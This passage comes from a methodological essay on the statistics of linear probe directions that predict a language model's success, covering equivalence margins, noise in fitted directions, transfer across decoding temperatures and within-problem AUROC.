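| 800 and 800 | 0.012 | 0.05 | ±0.03 |

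With a margin of 0.05, groups of the first two sizes couldn't establish equivalence even if their AUROCs were identical. If the true difference is zero, an 80% chance of establishing equivalence requires about 810 successes and 810 failures in each group. Clustering raises these numbers.

The team should choose the margin before looking at the results, since otherwise it can pick one just wide enough for the equivalence test to succeed. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, suggests that researchers with no theoretical or practical basis for a margin use the smallest effect their sample can reliably test. This is workable, but it gives smaller samples wider margins. With 50 successes and 50 failures per group, the margin would be about 0.20, and a fall from 0.75 to 0.56 would count as negligible. It makes more sense to base the margin on the loss that would undermine the claim. If the direction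 reaches 0.80 and a simple baseline reaches 0.72, a drop of 0.08 would eliminate the direction's advantage, so the margin should be smaller than that.

A statistically significant difference can also fall within the margin. With enough data, the team might find that the AUROC really is 0.01 lower on hard problems and still reasonably call the finding stable.

### Noise in the direction itself

The direction is an estimate, like its AUROC, because a different sample of training problems would have given a different vector. The discussion so far has treated the direction as fixed and considered only the uncertainty in its AUROC. The uncertainty in the direction matters if the team wants to interpret the vector, steer with it or compare it with another one.

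Fitted directions are usually compared by their cosine. Random unit vectors are too easy a baseline to beat, because hidden states vary much more along some axes than others, and a fitted direction tends to lie along those axes even when there is nothing to find. Two random unit vectors in $d$ dimensions have an average cosine of zero, with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{d}$, or about 0.016 when $d$ is 4,096. Against that baseline, a cosine of 0.10 between two fitted directions is about six standard deviations above zero. But if all the variance were spread evenly over just 25 dimensions, mean-difference directions fitted to random labels would have cosines with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{25} = 0.2$.

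Shuffling the labels gives a fairer comparison. The team repeatedly reassigns the outcomes at random, refits the direction in the same way and records the cosine. To test a claim about problems, it should move each problem's outcomes together as a block. To test its claim about attempts, it should shuffle outcomes only within each problem, which preserves the problem's difficulty.

Beating this null shows that two directions have something in common, but not how precisely the team has estimated either one. A probe can predict well even if its direction is mostly noise. Suppose that each of the 4,096 numbers varies independently with a standard deviation of 1 within each class, and that the true class means are 3.4 apart. The team estimates a mean-difference direction from 100 successes and 100 failures. The squared length of the true difference is about 11.6, while the noise adds about $4096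 \times (1/100 + 1/100) \approx 82$. The resulting direction still has an AUROC of about 0.80 on new data, because the noise adds random variation to the scores of new attempts without shifting them towards either class. But a second direction, estimated from 100 other successes and 100 other failures, would have a cosine of only about $11.6/(11.6 + 82) = 0.12$ with the first.

Said, Oguntade and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility*, found this pattern in real models. They estimated directions that separate pleased from annoyed messages in English, Hausa and Yoruba. To measure *split-half reliability*, they repeatedly divided 15 topics into two sets, fitted a direction to each set and averaged the cosines between the two directions. They kept all the messages on a topic in the same half, for the same reason that the team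 must keep a problem's attempts together. Across four models, the average cosine was 0.74 to 0.87 for English but only 0.10 to 0.40 for Yoruba. In the model that scored 0.10, a probe at the same layer still classified 62.5% of Yoruba messages correctly, where chance was 50%.

Said and colleagues found that mean-difference directions were more repeatable than logistic regression weights in all 23 comparisons. In one Hausa case, the cosines were 0.76 for mean difference and 0.29 for logistic regression. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because they chose the layers to suit the mean-difference method. Still, the team used logistic regression, so it should check how repeatable its direction is before interpreting it. High repeatability wouldn't establish what the direction represents. In one early layer, agreement between the halves was 0.94 for a direction that almost exactly matched sentence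 length.

Comparing vectors from two samples overstates their stability if the samples overlap. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) reports that for most of 36 datasets, a vector from 100 pairs of examples had a cosine above 0.9 with a reference vector from 500 pairs. But the 100 pairs came from those 500, so even pure noise would produce a cosine of about $\sqrt{100/500} = 0.45$. If the noise is independent across pairs, a cosine of 0.9 with the reference corresponds to about 0.76 between vectors from two separate samples of 100 pairs.

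Split-half reliability understates the precision of the full estimate, because each half has only half the data. The Spearman–Brown formula corrects for this. If the halves agree with a cosine of $r$, two directions that each used the full amount of data should agree at about

$$g(r) = \frac{2r}{1+r}.$$

Noise also lowers the cosine between directions from two different conditions, $A$ and $B$. If the true directions were identical and the errors independent, the expected cosine would be about

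$$h = \sqrt{g(r_A)\,g(r_B)},$$

so researchers should compare an observed cosine $c$ with $h$ instead of with 1. The ratio $c/h$ estimates what the cosine would be without noise.

One case from Said and colleagues shows how much difference this can make. For one of Google's Gemma 4 models, the direction from Hausa messages by native writers had a cosine of 0.429 with the direction from human translations of English messages. The split-half cosines were 0.762 and 0.457, which the formula raises to 0.865 and 0.627. So $h = \sqrt{0.865 \times 0.627} \approx 0.737$, and the corrected cosine is 0.429/0.737, or about 0.58. The 95% interval for $h - c$ runs from −0.175 to 0.789, so the data are compatible with both identical directions and very different ones.

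Sometimes the correction shows that noise does not explain a low correlation. *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) reports how irrelevant context changed eight models' accuracy on individual exam questions. The changes hardly correlated between models. On one benchmark, the corrected reliabilities were at least 0.75, so a true correlation of 0.30 would still have appeared as at least 0.22 despite the noise.

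The correction fails if the two directions share their errors. Said and colleagues also compared the native Hausa and Yoruba messages with versions that had been machine-translated into English and back. In all 15 comparisons the observed cosine was higher than $h$. For one pair the cosine was 0.926 and $h$ was 0.856, so dividing would give a corrected cosine of 1.08, which is impossible. The two sets of messages had the same topics and almost the same content, so both directions had similar errors. Directions that the team fits at two temperatures on the same 500 problems would also share errors, and fitting them on separate halves of the problems would avoid this.

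## Testing across decoding settings

The team called its direction robust partly because the AUROC was close to 0.80 at all three temperatures. But "stable across temperatures" could describe at least four different results, and a team can get one without the others.

### Four questions in one phrase

Suppose the team fits a direction at temperature 0.7 and then moves to 1.0. It could ask about:

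- *Transfer:* does the old direction, unchanged, predict success at the new temperature?
- *Refitting:* does a new probe, trained on attempts at 1.0, predict success there as well as the old probe did at 0.7?
- *Agreement:* do the old and new directions point the same way?
- *Intervention:* does changing hidden states along the direction affect behaviour in the same way at both temperatures?

If a probe refitted at a new temperature performs well, that shows only that success is decodable at both temperatures. It is weak evidence that the original probe transfers, because the new probe may rely on something else. The original probe can also transfer even if its direction differs from the refitted one, since even perpendicular directions can give the same scores.

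A better guide to transfer takes into account how hidden states vary. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) compares two directions $w_A$ and $w_B$ by

$$\cos_\Sigma(w_A,w_B)=\frac{w_A^\top\Sigma\, w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^\top\Sigma\, w_A}\,\sqrt{w_B^\top\Sigma\, w_B}},$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the hidden states in the test data. This is the correlation between the two directions' scores on that data. Across truthfulness probes from different domains, it explained 98% of the variance in how well a probe from one domain worked in another, while the ordinary cosine explained 56%. The hidden states had 8,192 numbers but varied mostly along fewer than 100 dimensions, so the ordinary cosine gave a lot of weight to differences that hardly affected any score.

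The ordinary cosine still matters for a team that wants to interpret the vector or steer with it, but it needs a baseline for comparison. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) fitted directions that distinguish prompts framed as an evaluation from prompts framed as real use. Directions from separate halves of the tasks had a cosine of 0.9995 when the framing text was the same and 0.37 when it was different. The 0.37 is informative because the 0.9995 rules out sampling noise as the cause.

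Testing an intervention across decoding settings requires repeating the intervention itself. In *Do Language Models Know Which Words Steer Their Reasoning?*, Jiang, Lei and colleagues (2026) searched each prompt for an influential word that the model judged irrelevant, zeroed the vectors that the model had stored for that word, and generated the answer again. Under greedy decoding, this raised one small model's accuracy on GSM8K from 72.3% to 81.2%. In five runs at temperature 1.0 on 300 of the questions, average accuracy rose from 74.1% to 79.6%, a smaller but still substantial gain. The researchers reused the words they had selected under greedy decoding, so they describe this as a test of stability to decoding, not a repeat of the full procedure. Interventions don't always carry over this well. One of Liu's steering methods barely changed accuracy at temperature 0.1 but lowered it by 6.7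 percentage points in a smaller test at 0.8.

### When only the labels change

The team's original direction used the hidden state at the end of the prompt, which temperature can't affect. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) used the same position, with a probe that predicted whether the model's first attempt at a programming task would pass the tests. The probe's AUROC was 0.881, compared with 0.657 for prompt length. Repeating that experiment at another temperature would change some of the pass and fail labels but not the hidden states.

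Let $s_i$ be the score of problem $i$ and $p_i$ the model's success rate on it at a given temperature. With many attempts per problem, the AUROC is

$$\text{AUROC}=\frac{\sum_i\sum_j p_i\,(1-p_j)\,c_{ij}}{\sum_i\sum_j p_i\,(1-p_j)},$$

where $c_{ij}$ is 1 if $s_i>s_j$, ½ if the scores are equal and 0 otherwise. The scores don't depend on temperature, so only the success rates can change the result. If a higher temperature makes hard problems a little easier and easy ones a little harder, but leaves them in roughly the same order, then any direction that worked before will still work.

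This holds even for a direction that contains no information about individual attempts. Suppose half the problems are easy and half are hard, and the model succeeds on 90% of its attempts at the easy ones and 10% at the hard ones. The direction's score is 1 for every easy problem and 0 for every hard one. Then 90% of successes come from easy problems and 90% of failures from hard ones. In a random pair of a success and a failure, the success has the higher score with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and the two tie with probability 0.18. Ties count half, so the AUROC is 0.81 + 0.09 = 0.90.

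If a higher temperature changes the success rates to 85% and 15%, a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure with probability 0.7225 and ties with it with probability 0.255, so the AUROC is still 0.85. The team would probably call this stable, even though the score only labels the kind of problem and its AUROC within any single problem is 0.5 at both temperatures. The AUROC would fall to 0.70 only if the success rates moved to 70% and 30%.

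A change in AUROC is just as hard to interpret. Suppose the model now answers by majority vote of five, and all wrong attempts at a problem give the same wrong answer. The vote is then correct when at least three of the five attempts are, which happens 99.1% of the time on easy problems and 0.9% on hard ones. The AUROC rises from 0.90 to 0.99 because voting removes most of the randomness from the labels, even though the model, the problems and the scores are the same.

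Temperature can also affect some problems much more than others. *The Communication Bottleneck* (2026) tested how accurately Microsoft's Phi-4 model could turn nested expressions into text and back. As the temperature rose from 0 to 1, accuracy on expressions five levels deep fell from 34.6% to 12.7%, while accuracy on expressions two levels deep stayed between 53% and 63%. If there were equal numbers of both kinds and accuracy on the shallow ones stayed at 58%, the AUROC for predicting success from depth alone would rise from 0.62 to 0.75. A researcher might conclude that the model's internal signal of its own success becomes clearer at high temperatures, even though the AUROC would have risen only because accuracy on deep expressions fell.

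### Separate probes for separate decoding rules

Lugoloobi and colleagues ran the closest published parallel to the team's original experiment. They trained separate probes for greedy decoding and for a majority vote of five, so their results are about probes refitted to each setting. They don't show whether the greedy probe would predict the outcome of a vote, or whether the two probes' directions are similar.

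The refitted probes' performance varied with the model and the decoding setting. For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the average AUROC was 0.84 for greedy success and 0.76 for majority-vote success. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, a general model of the same size, it was 0.68 for greedy success and 0.85 for majority-vote success. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the two averages were almost equal. Lugoloobi and colleagues suggest that greedy decoding makes the labels less noisy, and that voting helps weaker models with problems they can only just solve.

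These differences need less explanation than they seem to, because each average gives equal weight to three test sets of very different sizes. The table shows this for the first of these models and for GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI with adjustable reasoning effort.

| Test set | Problems | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, greedy | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, majority vote | GPT-OSS-20B, low effort | GPT-OSS-20B, high effort |
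|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 5,000 | 0.837 | 0.838 | 0.848 | 0.855 |
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 0.762 | 0.717 | 0.767 | 0.680 |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 0.911 | 0.712 | 0.731 | 0.375 |
| Average | | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.64 |

The greedy and majority-vote probes did equally well on MATH, by far the largest set. About four fifths of the gap between their averages comes from the 30 AIME problems. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B solved two of these under greedy decoding, so the greedy probe's AUROC of 0.911 is based on 2 × 28 = 56 pairs of a success and a failure. The model solved five with majority voting. By Hanley and McNeil's formula, both AIME AUROCs have a standard error of about 0.14, so the difference of 0.20 between them could easily be chance.

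The reversed order for Qwen2.5-1.5B is even less certain. With majority vote, the model solved one AIME problem, and its average of 0.85 includes an AUROC of 0.931 based on that single success. With greedy decoding, it solved none, so the AUROC for AIME is undefined and the two averages can't cover the same problem sets.

Lugoloobi and colleagues also report that the average for GPT-OSS-20B fell from 0.78 to 0.70 to 0.64 as reasoning effort rose from low to medium to high. Again, about four fifths of the fall comes from AIME, where the model failed only two problems at high effort, and there was no fall on MATH. The paper has better evidence of a decline from 2,975 problems from the AMC, another set of school competitions. The AUROC there fell from 0.793 to 0.735 to 0.691, a drop too large to dismiss as noise with that many problems.

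The cause of the drop on the AMC is less clear. A classifier that used only which words appeared in each problem also got worse, from 0.692 to 0.625. Success at high effort may therefore be harder to predict from the problem by any method, perhaps because the remaining failures depend more on chance. Reasoning effort is also more than a decoding setting, because users set it in the system prompt, so changing it changes the hidden states as well as the labels.

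Lugoloobi and colleagues report no AUROC at a second sampling temperature for any model, although they say that their probes remain stable across sampling temperatures. The appendix lists one temperature for each model: 1.0 for GPT-OSS-20B, 0.7 for the Qwen maths models, 0.6 for a distilled DeepSeek model and 0.2 for the coding models. The evidence for stability is a comparison between greedy decoding and majority vote. That comparison is reassuring on MATH, but it doesn't show whether the probes remain stable between temperatures of, say, 0.3 and 1.0.

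A paper can also vary the temperature without measuring the right quantity. In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) used hidden states under greedy decoding to estimate when a model had settled on an answer, and compared this with when the answer appeared in its written reasoning. To check whether their findings depended on decoding, they reran two combinations of model and benchmark at temperature 0.6, with 60 problems each, and measured accuracy, length and how often three samples gave the same answer. Accuracy changed from 66.7% to 60.0% in one and from 95.0% to 97.2% in the other. They concluded that their pattern was not an artefact of the decoding strategy. But they did not repeat the hidden-state measurement, so the pattern could have changed considerably without affecting any of these numbers.

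### A case where the directions differed

Temperature can change the hidden states as well as the labels when the states are read during or after an attempt. Liu read the hidden state at the last token of each finished answer to medical exam questions and compared directions at two temperatures.

At each layer, Liu computed a direction as the difference between the mean hidden states of correct and incorrect attempts. The reference directions came from 12,000 attempts at temperature 0.8. Liu generated ten attempts at each of 10,178 training questions, then selected 2,000 failures of each of three kinds and 6,000 correct attempts at the same questions. The comparison directions came from five attempts at each of 397 training questions at temperature 0.1, which gave 1,111 correct and 869 incorrect attempts. The cosine between the reference and comparison directions averaged 0.41 at the three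 layers where classification worked best and 0.35 over all 32 layers.

Liu tested three explanations other than temperature:

- *The mix of failures.* Errors of medical knowledge made up 69% of failures at temperature 0.1 and 33% in the reference data. Reweighting the reference failures to match gave a direction with a cosine above 0.98 to the original.
- *Sample size.* A random subsample of the reference data, with 1,111 correct and 869 incorrect attempts, gave a cosine above 0.99 to the full direction.
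- *Question difficulty.* At temperature 0.1, all five attempts had the same outcome on nearly half the questions, so the direction might have separated easy questions from hard ones. Liu fitted another direction using only the 208 questions with both outcomes, comparing correct and incorrect attempts at the same question. Its cosine with the reference was still only 0.36 to 0.41.

Liu concluded that the low cosine reflects "a genuine geometric shift in how correctness is encoded at different temperatures." The controls make this more plausible, especially the comparison within questions. But the questions changed along with the temperature, since the new direction came from 397 questions and the reference from a sample across the whole training set. The subsample matched the number of attempts but apparently not the number of questions, and at temperature 0.1, five attempts at a question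 often produce nearly the same answer.

A rough calculation suggests that the noise from having fewer questions doesn't explain the result on its own. After allowing for the overlap between the subsample and the full data, a cosine of 0.99 implies that the squared length of the noise in the subsample's direction was about 2.5% of the squared length of the true difference. If all five attempts at a question shared the same noise, this would rise to about 12%, and the expected cosine between the directions at the two temperatures would still be about 0.94. This assumes that the true difference is equally long at both temperatures and that attempts in the subsample are nearly independent, but both assumptions would have to be badly wrong to bring the expected cosine down to 0.41.

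A systematic difference between the questions is harder to exclude. The 208 questions with mixed outcomes at temperature 0.1 are unusual because the model answers them sometimes correctly and sometimes incorrectly even when it samples almost greedily. Correct and incorrect answers might differ in a way specific to such questions at any temperature. Liu could test this without generating new text, because the 397 questions come from the training set, for which Liu already has ten attempts per question at temperature 0.8. A direction computed from those attempts would show how much of the difference remains when the questions are the same.

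Even if the whole effect remained, "how correctness is encoded" would be a misleading description. The same text produces the same hidden states at every temperature, so temperature changes which texts the model writes, not how it encodes them. At 0.8, some failures are accidents of sampling, while at 0.1 most are errors the model makes consistently. The average difference in hidden states between right and wrong answers could easily depend on which kind of error is more common.

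Liu also tested whether a correctness probe trained at temperature 0.8 transfers to 0.1. Its AUROC was 0.716 on held-out attempts at 0.8 and 0.610 on one attempt at each of 1,273 test questions at 0.1. The 95% intervals (0.699 to 0.732 and 0.577 to 0.642) do not overlap, so the drop is not just sampling noise. Liu attributes it mainly to temperature and notes that the drop is consistent with the cosine of 0.41.

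This explanation has some support. The probe did just as well in cross-validation that kept each question's attempts together, so new questions alone don't explain the fall. The test labels weren't generally harder to predict either, since a score based on the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities improved from 0.505 to 0.569. But the held-out attempts were half correct and half incorrect, with equal numbers of the three kinds of failure, while the test attempts had their natural mix. If the probe is worse at detecting errors of medical knowledge, it would do worse at temperature 0.1 simply because those errors are more common there. Liu's reweighting tested whether the mix of failures changes the direction, but not whether it changes the AUROC.

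The cosine similarity adds little to the argument. It compares mean-difference directions at layers 14, 16 and 17, while the AUROC comes from a logistic regression at layer 21. Ordinary cosine similarity also predicts transfer poorly, as the truthfulness probes showed.

### The crossed design

Liu's experiment has results for a probe trained at 0.8 and tested at both temperatures. A full design would train at every temperature and test at every temperature, on the same problems. The imaginary team can do this with its refitted direction, which it reads after 200 tokens:

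1. Choose the layer, the reading position and the largest acceptable loss of AUROC in advance.
2. Split the problems once into a training set and a test set, and use the same split at every temperature.
3. Generate the same number of attempts at every problem at each temperature.
4. Collect the hidden states by running the finished text through the model again, as in *LLM Reasoning as Trajectories* (2026).
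5. Fit one direction per temperature on the training problems, and test each one on the test problems at all temperatures.
6. Bootstrap the test problems to get intervals for the differences.

With three temperatures, this gives nine AUROCs. The results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| Direction fitted at | Tested at 0.3 | Tested at 0.7 | Tested at 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.73 |
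| 0.7 | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| 1.0 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.75 |

Write $A(t,t')$ for the AUROC of a direction fitted at temperature $t$ and tested at $t'$. The fall that a researcher sees on moving to a new temperature has two parts:

$$A(t,t)-A(t,t')=\underbrace{A(t,t)-A(t',t')}_{\text{success is harder to predict}}+\underbrace{A(t',t')-A(t,t')}_{\text{the old direction is worse than a new one}}.$$

In the table, the direction fitted at 0.3 falls from 0.80 to 0.73 when the team tests it at 1.0. A direction fitted at 1.0 scores 0.75 there (the lower right cell), so 0.05 of the drop comes from success being harder to predict at 1.0 and 0.02 from using the direction fitted at 0.3. Without that cell, the team might have attributed the whole 0.07 drop to the direction.

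Liu's experiment lacks this cell, so the published numbers fit two different outcomes. A probe trained and tested at temperature 0.1 might reach 0.62, in which case the old direction is nearly as good as a new one and the labels explain the fall from 0.716 to 0.610. Or it might reach 0.72, in which case the old direction does much worse than a new one.

*DistDNA* (2026), which tries to identify a language model from its outputs, already uses parts of this design. It tested 41 model checkpoints with the same 100 prompts and random seeds at nine decoding settings. For identification, it kept the reference samples at one setting and varied the setting of the samples to identify. This corresponds to a single row of the table, which is enough to test transfer but not to separate the two parts of a fall.

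The team should also fill in the same table for comparisons between attempts at the same problem, since its revised claim is about those comparisons. This is harder at low temperatures, where fewer problems have both successes and failures. Greedy decoding in a fixed computing environment gives only one outcome per problem, so there are no pairs to compare. Because the set of usable problems changes with temperature, the team should compare temperatures using only the problems that have both outcomes at every temperature, and report how many there are.

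Sampling noise in the labels is another difficulty, but researchers can avoid it when answers are short. Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, gave language models a political questionnaire with four options per question. They calculated each model's expected score from its probabilities for the options instead of sampling an answer. This let them separate variance due to the model's own randomness from variance due to prompt changes, across 300 combinations of language, wording and format. A maths solution is too long for this calculation, so the team has to estimate each success rate from repeated attempts.

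For a reading after 200 tokens, temperature influences both the first 200 tokens, which determine the hidden state, and the rest of the attempt, which determines whether it succeeds. To separate these effects, the team can generate the first 200 tokens at 0.3, then continue the same text several times at 0.3 and several times at 1.0. The scores are identical in both cases, so any change in AUROC must come from the continuations. Generating beginnings at both temperatures and continuing them all at 0.3 shows whether the direction also works on text the model writes at 1.0.

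### What a passed check establishes

Suppose the direction fitted at 0.7 predicts success within the team's margin of the directions refitted at 0.3 and 1.0, and the intervals are narrow enough to support this. The team can then say that the same vector works throughout that range on problems like these, almost as well as a vector fitted for each temperature. The finding is therefore not an artefact of one decoding setting, and someone who deploys the direction as a monitor won't need to collect new labels when the temperature changes within that range.

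How much more a pass establishes depends on where in the text the team read the hidden state. At the end of the prompt, a pass means changing the temperature hasn't greatly changed which problems the model tends to solve, which most people would have expected. After 200 tokens, a pass is more impressive, because the direction has worked on hidden states from text the model would rarely write at the original temperature. But a direction that tracks only difficulty can pass in both cases, as long as the problem's difficulty can still be read from the hidden state.

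## Testing across groups of problems

The team also found similar AUROCs on easy, medium and hard problems. Grouping problems this way mainly tests whether a result holds for different kinds of problems. It can't rule out that the direction only tracks difficulty, because problems within a group still differ in difficulty. Ruling that out requires comparing attempts at the same problem.

### Setting up the comparison

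The team should fix its groups before it sees any outcomes, using only what is known before the model answers, such as a problem's source, topic or published difficulty level. In *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026) used difficulty tiers assigned by the makers of LiveClawBench, a set of tasks for AI agents. Across 17 models, the agents failed 31% of attempts in the lowest tier, 71% in the middle one and 96% in the highest. The tiers track difficulty without depending on the attempts under test. The highest tier has few successes, so an AUROC there will be imprecise. The team should report each group's AUROC with its interval and the numbers of successes and failures.

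Showing that a result differs between groups requires a test of the difference itself. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, Kirin (2026) did this for two versions of a small model that runs its layers four times per token. A probe read the start of two answers to the same logic question, one correct and one incorrect. It scored the correct answer higher in 72% of pairs for one version (95% interval 65% to 78%) and 57% for the other (46% to 67%), a difference of 15 percentage points (interval 2 to 27). The probe probably does work better on the first version's answers, but the difference may arise because the two versions gave both correct and incorrect answers on different sets of questions.

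A regression can do the same job. With $s$ for the score and $g$ equal to 1 for hard problems and 0 for easy ones, the model is

$$\log\frac{P(\text{success})}{P(\text{failure})} = a + b\,s + c\,g + d\,s\,g.$$

The term $c$ accounts for the difference in success rates between the groups, and $d$ measures how much the slope differs between them. Testing whether $d$ is zero is an *interaction test*, and the standard error of the estimate of $d$ has to allow for repeated attempts at each problem.

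Two groups of problems can have the same slope but different AUROCs. If scores are normally distributed with the same standard deviation $\sigma$ among successes and failures, the AUROC is $\Phi(b\sigma/\sqrt{2})$, where $b$ is the slope and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A slope of 1 gives an AUROC of 0.76 if $\sigma$ is 1 and 0.64 if it is 0.5. A group of very similar problems can therefore have a lower AUROC because its scores vary less, even if the same difference in score changes the odds of success by the same factor in every group. Since the team's claim is about AUROC, the team should bootstrap the difference in AUROC and use the regression to help explain it.

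With many groups, the highest and lowest estimates are usually the luckiest and unluckiest. *Shrinkage* corrects for this by moving each estimate towards the average:

$$\hat A_k^{\text{shrunk}} = \bar A + \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + SE_k^2}\,(\hat A_k - \bar A),$$

where $\tau^2$ is the variance of the true AUROCs across groups. Suppose five topics have AUROCs of 0.86, 0.82, 0.79, 0.77 and 0.71, each with a standard error of 0.05. Their observed variance is 0.00315, and noise alone would produce 0.0025, so the estimate of $\tau^2$ is 0.00065. Each topic keeps about a fifth of its distance from the mean, and the range shrinks from 0.71–0.86 to 0.77–0.80. A test of whether all five are equal gives a p-value of 0.28, so the team shouldn't write a paragraph about why the direction struggles with the last topic. Five groups give only a rough estimate of $\tau^2$, and if the team expects a trend with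 difficulty, it should shrink towards the trend.

Real differences between problem groups can be large, so shrinkage is no reason to stop looking for them. After correcting for length, Gjølbye and colleagues found a median correlation between directness and difficulty of 0.41 on programming problems but only 0.05 on MATH.

### When the total and the groups disagree

An association in the full data can disappear or reverse within subgroups, which *Ice Cream Doesn't Cause Drowning* (2025) defines as Simpson's paradox. According to *Simpson's Bias in NLP Training* (2021), Blyth gave it that name in 1972, after Edward Simpson's work of 1951. Here is an invented case with 200 attempts and a score that is either high or low:

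| Problems | Successes among high scores | Successes among low scores | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 64 of 80 (80%) | 18 of 20 (90%) | 0.45 |
| Hard | 2 of 20 (10%) | 16 of 80 (20%) | 0.45 |
| All | 66 of 100 (66%) | 34 of 100 (34%) | 0.66 |

Attempts with high scores succeed less often than other attempts in both groups of problems but almost twice as often overall, because 80 of the 100 high scores are on easy problems.

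*The Reliance Hypothesis* (2026) found a similar pattern in real data when it compared models' confidence in their answers with how much the answers depended on the written reasoning. The correlation was −0.97 across languages but −0.01 across items within a language. As the paper points out, these results are compatible. A cause that acts on a whole language, such as the model knowing less in it, would produce this pattern. The correlation across languages is therefore not evidence about individual answers.

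The result also depends on what the comparison holds fixed. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026) found that failed attempts were longer than successful ones for every coding agent it studied, by 14% to 112%. Across different agents on the same task, successful attempts were longer, at 44.0 steps against 39.6. Agents fail more on hard tasks, and hard tasks take more steps, which may explain part of the first result. The second result may partly reflect better agents working for longer, because that comparison lets the agent vary.

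For that reason, a comparison within problems should also hold the model fixed. *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* (2026) pooled several models' attempts at the same software issues. Two trained predictors of failure had AUROCs of 0.60 and 0.61 within issues, while knowing only which model made the attempt gave 0.72. The team has one model but three temperatures, so it should compare attempts at the same problem and the same temperature. Otherwise, a score that detects high-temperature text could appear to predict failure.

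Mixing problem sets has a similar effect. *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (2026) gave every task the average difficulty of its benchmark and reached an AUROC of 0.806 for predicting agents' success, although these averages can't rank two tasks from the same benchmark. If the team pools school problems with olympiad problems, a direction that encodes which set a problem came from could score well for the same reason.

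### Two kinds of pairs

Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, writes the pooled AUROC as a weighted average of two parts. Each pair of a success and a failure comes either from one problem or from two different problems. If $\lambda$ is the share of pairs from one problem, then

$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{pooled}} = \lambda\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{within}} + (1-\lambda)\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{between}}.$$

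If problem $c$ has $S_c$ successes and $F_c$ failures, it supplies $S_cF_c$ pairs of its own, so

$$\lambda = \frac{\sum_c S_cF_c}{\left(\sum_c S_c\right)\left(\sum_c F_c\right)}.$$

This share is usually tiny. Suppose the team makes ten attempts at each of 500 problems at one temperature, and success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Each problem supplies an average of 15 pairs of one success and one failure, for a total of 7,500 within-problem pairs. Across all problems, the 2,500 successes and 2,500 failures form 6.25 million pairs, so $\lambda$ is 0.0012. If the within-problem AUROC rose from 0.5 to a perfect 1.0 and nothing else changed, the pooled AUROC would rise by 0.0006.

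A small $\lambda$ doesn't prove that a pooled AUROC comes from problem difficulty, because a score that tracks individual attempts would also do better on pairs from different problems. But the pooled AUROC isn't enough to distinguish such a score from one that only ranks problems well.

Pairs from the same group are a similarly small share of published data. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found that pairs from the same model and task made up less than 0.07% of all pairs in their collections of agent attempts. In *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026), pairs from the same question made up about 1% on average. One of the paper's measures of a model's certainty had an AUROC of 0.801 on pairs from different questions and 0.583 on pairs from the same question. The pooled AUROC was 0.799, which hides the weaker result. AUROC was higher on pairs from different questions in all 60 combinations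 of model, dataset and measure.

With one attempt per problem, $\lambda$ is zero, and the dataset cannot show directly whether a score contains information about the attempt. Researchers can still test whether the score improves on a baseline that uses only the question, but the result depends on how good the baseline is. With many attempts per problem, they can calculate the within-problem AUROC, which is 0.5 for any score that measures only difficulty.

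The within-problem AUROC in the formula weights each problem by $S_cF_c$, its number of success-failure pairs. A problem with five successes and five failures therefore has a weight of 25, while a problem with nine successes and one failure has a weight of 9. Problems with only successes or only failures have zero weight. Weighting the remaining problems equally is also reasonable, but the team should choose in advance because the two versions measure slightly different quantities.

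To test against chance, the team can shuffle the outcomes within each problem many times. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues give the standard deviation of the resulting AUROCs as

$$\frac{\sqrt{\sum_c S_cF_c(S_c+F_c+1)/12}}{\sum_c S_cF_c}.$$

For the team's 500 problems at one temperature, the standard deviation is about 0.011. A within-problem AUROC of 0.55 would be more than four standard deviations above chance, so the sample is easily large enough to test the revised claim.

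The *leave-one-out pass rate*, a measure of difficulty, can cause confusion here. It scores each attempt by the success rate of the other attempts at the same problem. If the model solves a problem in six attempts out of ten, each success scores 5/9 and each failure scores 6/9. Failures always score higher than successes, so the within-problem AUROC is 0. As Bulut notes, this 0 comes only from the arithmetic, and the neutral value is still 0.5.

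### Why difficulty levels leave difficulty in

Grouping problems by difficulty narrows the range of success rates without making them equal. Suppose the model succeeds on 70% of attempts at half the problems in a level and on 30% at the other half. As in the earlier example with two kinds of problem, a score that only identifies which half a problem belongs to has an AUROC of 0.70, this time within a single level.

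The general formula is simple. Let $\bar p$ be the average success rate in a group and $D$ the average absolute difference between the success rates of two randomly chosen problems. With many problems, a score that ranks them perfectly by difficulty, and contains nothing about the attempt, has an AUROC of

$$A = \frac12 + \frac{D}{4\,\bar p\,(1-\bar p)}.$$

If success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the team divides the problems into three equal groups by their true success rates, this score reaches an AUROC of 0.70 on the hard group, 0.61 on the medium group and 0.70 on the easy group. With ten groups, the AUROC falls to 0.53 in the middle but still reaches 0.68 in the easiest and hardest groups. Real difficulty levels control for difficulty less well, since they match a particular model's success rates only loosely. The team's similar AUROCs on easy, medium and hard problems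 are therefore weak evidence against the difficulty explanation.

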